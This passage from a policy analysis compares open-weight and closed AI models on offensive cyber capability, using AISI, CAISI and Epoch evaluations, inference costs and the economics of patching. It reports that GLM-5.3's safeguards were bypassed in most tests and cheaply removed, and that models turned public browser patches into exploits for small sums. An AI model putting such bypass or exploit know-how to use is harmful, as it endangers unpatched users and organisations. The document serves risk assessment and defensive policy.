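AISI measured how long this takes for hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

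At R = 20, price alone gave a head start of 8 to 16 months. Open-weight models end the head start sooner than falling prices do, and resold access can end it even sooner.

AISI treats the result from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Yet a compute cap withholds the most capability in these long attacks. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps, then stalled with most of its 100 million tokens unused. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long period. In either case, more tokens wouldn't have let an attacker with that model finish the attack.

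The lag was also weak evidence of what would come next. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and in July AISI didn't know whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated company attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never gained full control of the program it was attacking, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole company attack in one of ten attempts.

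The assessment doesn't give the lag in months, and estimates depend on which result is used. Kimi K3's average was close to Opus 4.6's 16 steps, which implies a lag of five months. Kimi K3's one complete attack came three months after AISI first reported a complete attack by Mythos Preview. The best run matters more than the average to an attacker who can try again.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Crosley reports that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the American frontier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, compares it with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack, in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. On Anthropic's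 own harder test, GLM-5.3's rate was 4 per cent and Mythos Preview's was 6 per cent.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the dangers of its rival's model, but CAISI's figure of four months supports the same conclusion. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so members of Project Glasswing had a head start of less than five months in building exploits. Companies that repair their own code within weeks could use such a lead well, but it was too short for volunteer projects, since most of Anthropic's earliest reports still had no known patch when it ended.

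The ability to carry out whole attacks seems to have spread more slowly. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, which had worked with AISI on inference scaling. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. Crosley found no published attempt by GLM-5.3 at AISI's simulated company attack.

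Epoch AI found a longer lag than CAISI did. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several hacking benchmarks into one score and places GLM-5.3 where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The two estimates may be closer than they look. Mantell and Stewart (2026), summarising Barry's result in *The Epoch Brief* in late October, wrote that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of "6-7 months ago", which would mean around April. CAISI's four-month lag, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, also gives April.

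More recent figures cover general ability. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) measures how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

| Open-weight model | Assessed by | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
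| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by Crosley | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | General | 177 days |

Lags measured on public benchmarks can look shorter than they are. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai couldn't have trained on.

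### Whether costly inference makes weights matter less

Ord argues that open-weight models, and the theft of closed ones, matter less when performance depends on inference. He imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while the inference used on each task grows a hundredfold. A thief would get the model for free but would still have to pay to run it, which would be the larger expense. For the same reason, an open model that needed huge amounts of inference would be less useful to download.

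At AISI's prices, running costs would hardly stop a criminal with one valuable target. A run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, and even a hundred times that is only $4,600, which is little to someone who expects to make $100,000. Ord makes an exception for this kind of misuse, where a person needs strong performance on only a few tasks. He adds that inference scaling could make it easier, because weaker models could reach the necessary level if run for longer.

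His argument works better for large-scale attacks. Attacking 10,000 companies would cost $460,000 at $46 each but $46 million at $4,600 each, which few criminal groups could spend. But running costs have been falling, and at g = 50 the fall would cancel a hundredfold increase in about 14 months.

Attackers don't need their own chips to use GLM-5.3. In early October, ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 42 companies that host the model, with output prices starting at $1.32 per million tokens. A host can watch for abuse, but an attacker can move to another host or rent a machine. The model's safeguards also add little to the cost. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. Crosley reports that a team with no experience of the task removed them altogether for about $4,400, and that other developers published versions without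 safeguards within days of the model's release.

GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 also fits poorly with Ord's claim. The model had the same 100 million tokens as the closed models but got no further, so a large budget achieved much more with better weights. Someone who stole the best closed model's weights would have no lag, and an inference cost of a few hundred dollars per run wouldn't deter a government.

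### Why the largest spenders may stay ahead

The best results can stay expensive even as the price of matching last year's results falls. In November 2025 Anthropic's strongest model was Opus 4.5, which cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A year later it was Mythos 5.2, at $8 and $40. In Portilla's data, useful token budgets also grew on most benchmarks, so a user who always wants the best performance may pay more for each task every year.

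*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes a similar argument about training. Greater efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but it also lets the largest spenders train more capable models for the same money, so they still tend to reach new capabilities first.

Under rationing, the head start therefore recurs with each new capability. If R stays at 20 and g at 50, favoured users will get new capabilities nine months before everyone else both this year and next. If their budgets grow faster than other people's, the lead gets longer. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If favoured budgets grew at that rate for two years while everyone else's stayed flat, R would rise from 20 to 125 and the head start from 9 months to 15.

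AISI's hacking trends also suggest that a compute ration, in this case a token cap, could become more valuable as models improve. The trend is about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. If both trends continued for a year, the larger budget's advantage in horizon length would grow from about sevenfold to twentyfold, and capped users would go from 13 months behind to 20, although this is a long extrapolation from a short record.

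The most expensive results would stay exclusive the longest. OpenAI's proof about fluid motion cost about $6.5 million in tokens, and at g = 50 the cost of the same work would take more than two years to fall to $1,000. Until then, only wealthy organisations could repeat it, though these include rival AI companies and governments.

All these leads are over people who stay within the ration or pay similar prices for similar models. The lag between frontier and open-weight models also limits these leads, and AISI found that the lag in hacking had been shrinking while budgets at the frontier grew. A permanent lead of four to seven months may still be worth having, depending on what defenders do with it.

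### Fixed thresholds and contests

Some attacks require only a fixed result. When a browser maker repairs a flaw, the changed code often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the repair to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test for Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 turned published repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash did something similar with a repair to the Chrome browser. Crosley reports that this cost $20.40 and took eight hours of the model's work and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

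A defender with twenty times the budget can't make such an attack fail. Once attackers can afford the attack, price and rationing no longer protect against it, and further progress only makes it cheaper. At g = 50, the $1,000 attack would cost $20 a year later. The browser maker can still defend its users by delivering each repair sooner after publishing it, since the attacker has to finish before the repair arrives.

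A search for unknown flaws is closer to a contest, because each side's chances depend on what the other has already found. Suppose that the defender has D dollars, the attacker has A, and tokens cost p dollars each. The defender can buy D/p tokens and the attacker A/p, and

(D/p) / (A/p) = D/A.

If tokens become 50 times cheaper, both sides search 50 times as much, so the defender's relative advantage stays the same, as Breunig argued. Cheaper tokens may even help the defender, but in the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this happens only if somebody repairs more than half of what the defender finds.

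In a contest, a larger budget remains an advantage as prices fall, but a cap on the attacker's compute stops working once the attacker can run a good enough open-weight model without limits. A is then limited only by what the attacker can pay, while extra compute for the defender still raises D. Guaranteed compute for defenders should therefore stay useful for longer than limits on everyone else.

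Safety research is also partly a contest with capability research. Both get the same cheaper inference, so the outcome depends on the share each one gets. But checking a particular model before its release is more like a fixed task, so cheaper inference helps the researchers doing it.

Finding an unknown flaw is a contest that defenders with more compute are more likely to win. Once they publish the repair, exploiting the flaw becomes a threshold that attackers can meet with an open model and $1,000, and everyone who hasn't installed the update is exposed. Project Glasswing found many flaws before attackers did, but every repair it prompted in public code also started a race between attackers and everyone who needed to update. A hospital that takes three months to install updates can lose that race even if defenders found the flaw a year before any attacker could have.
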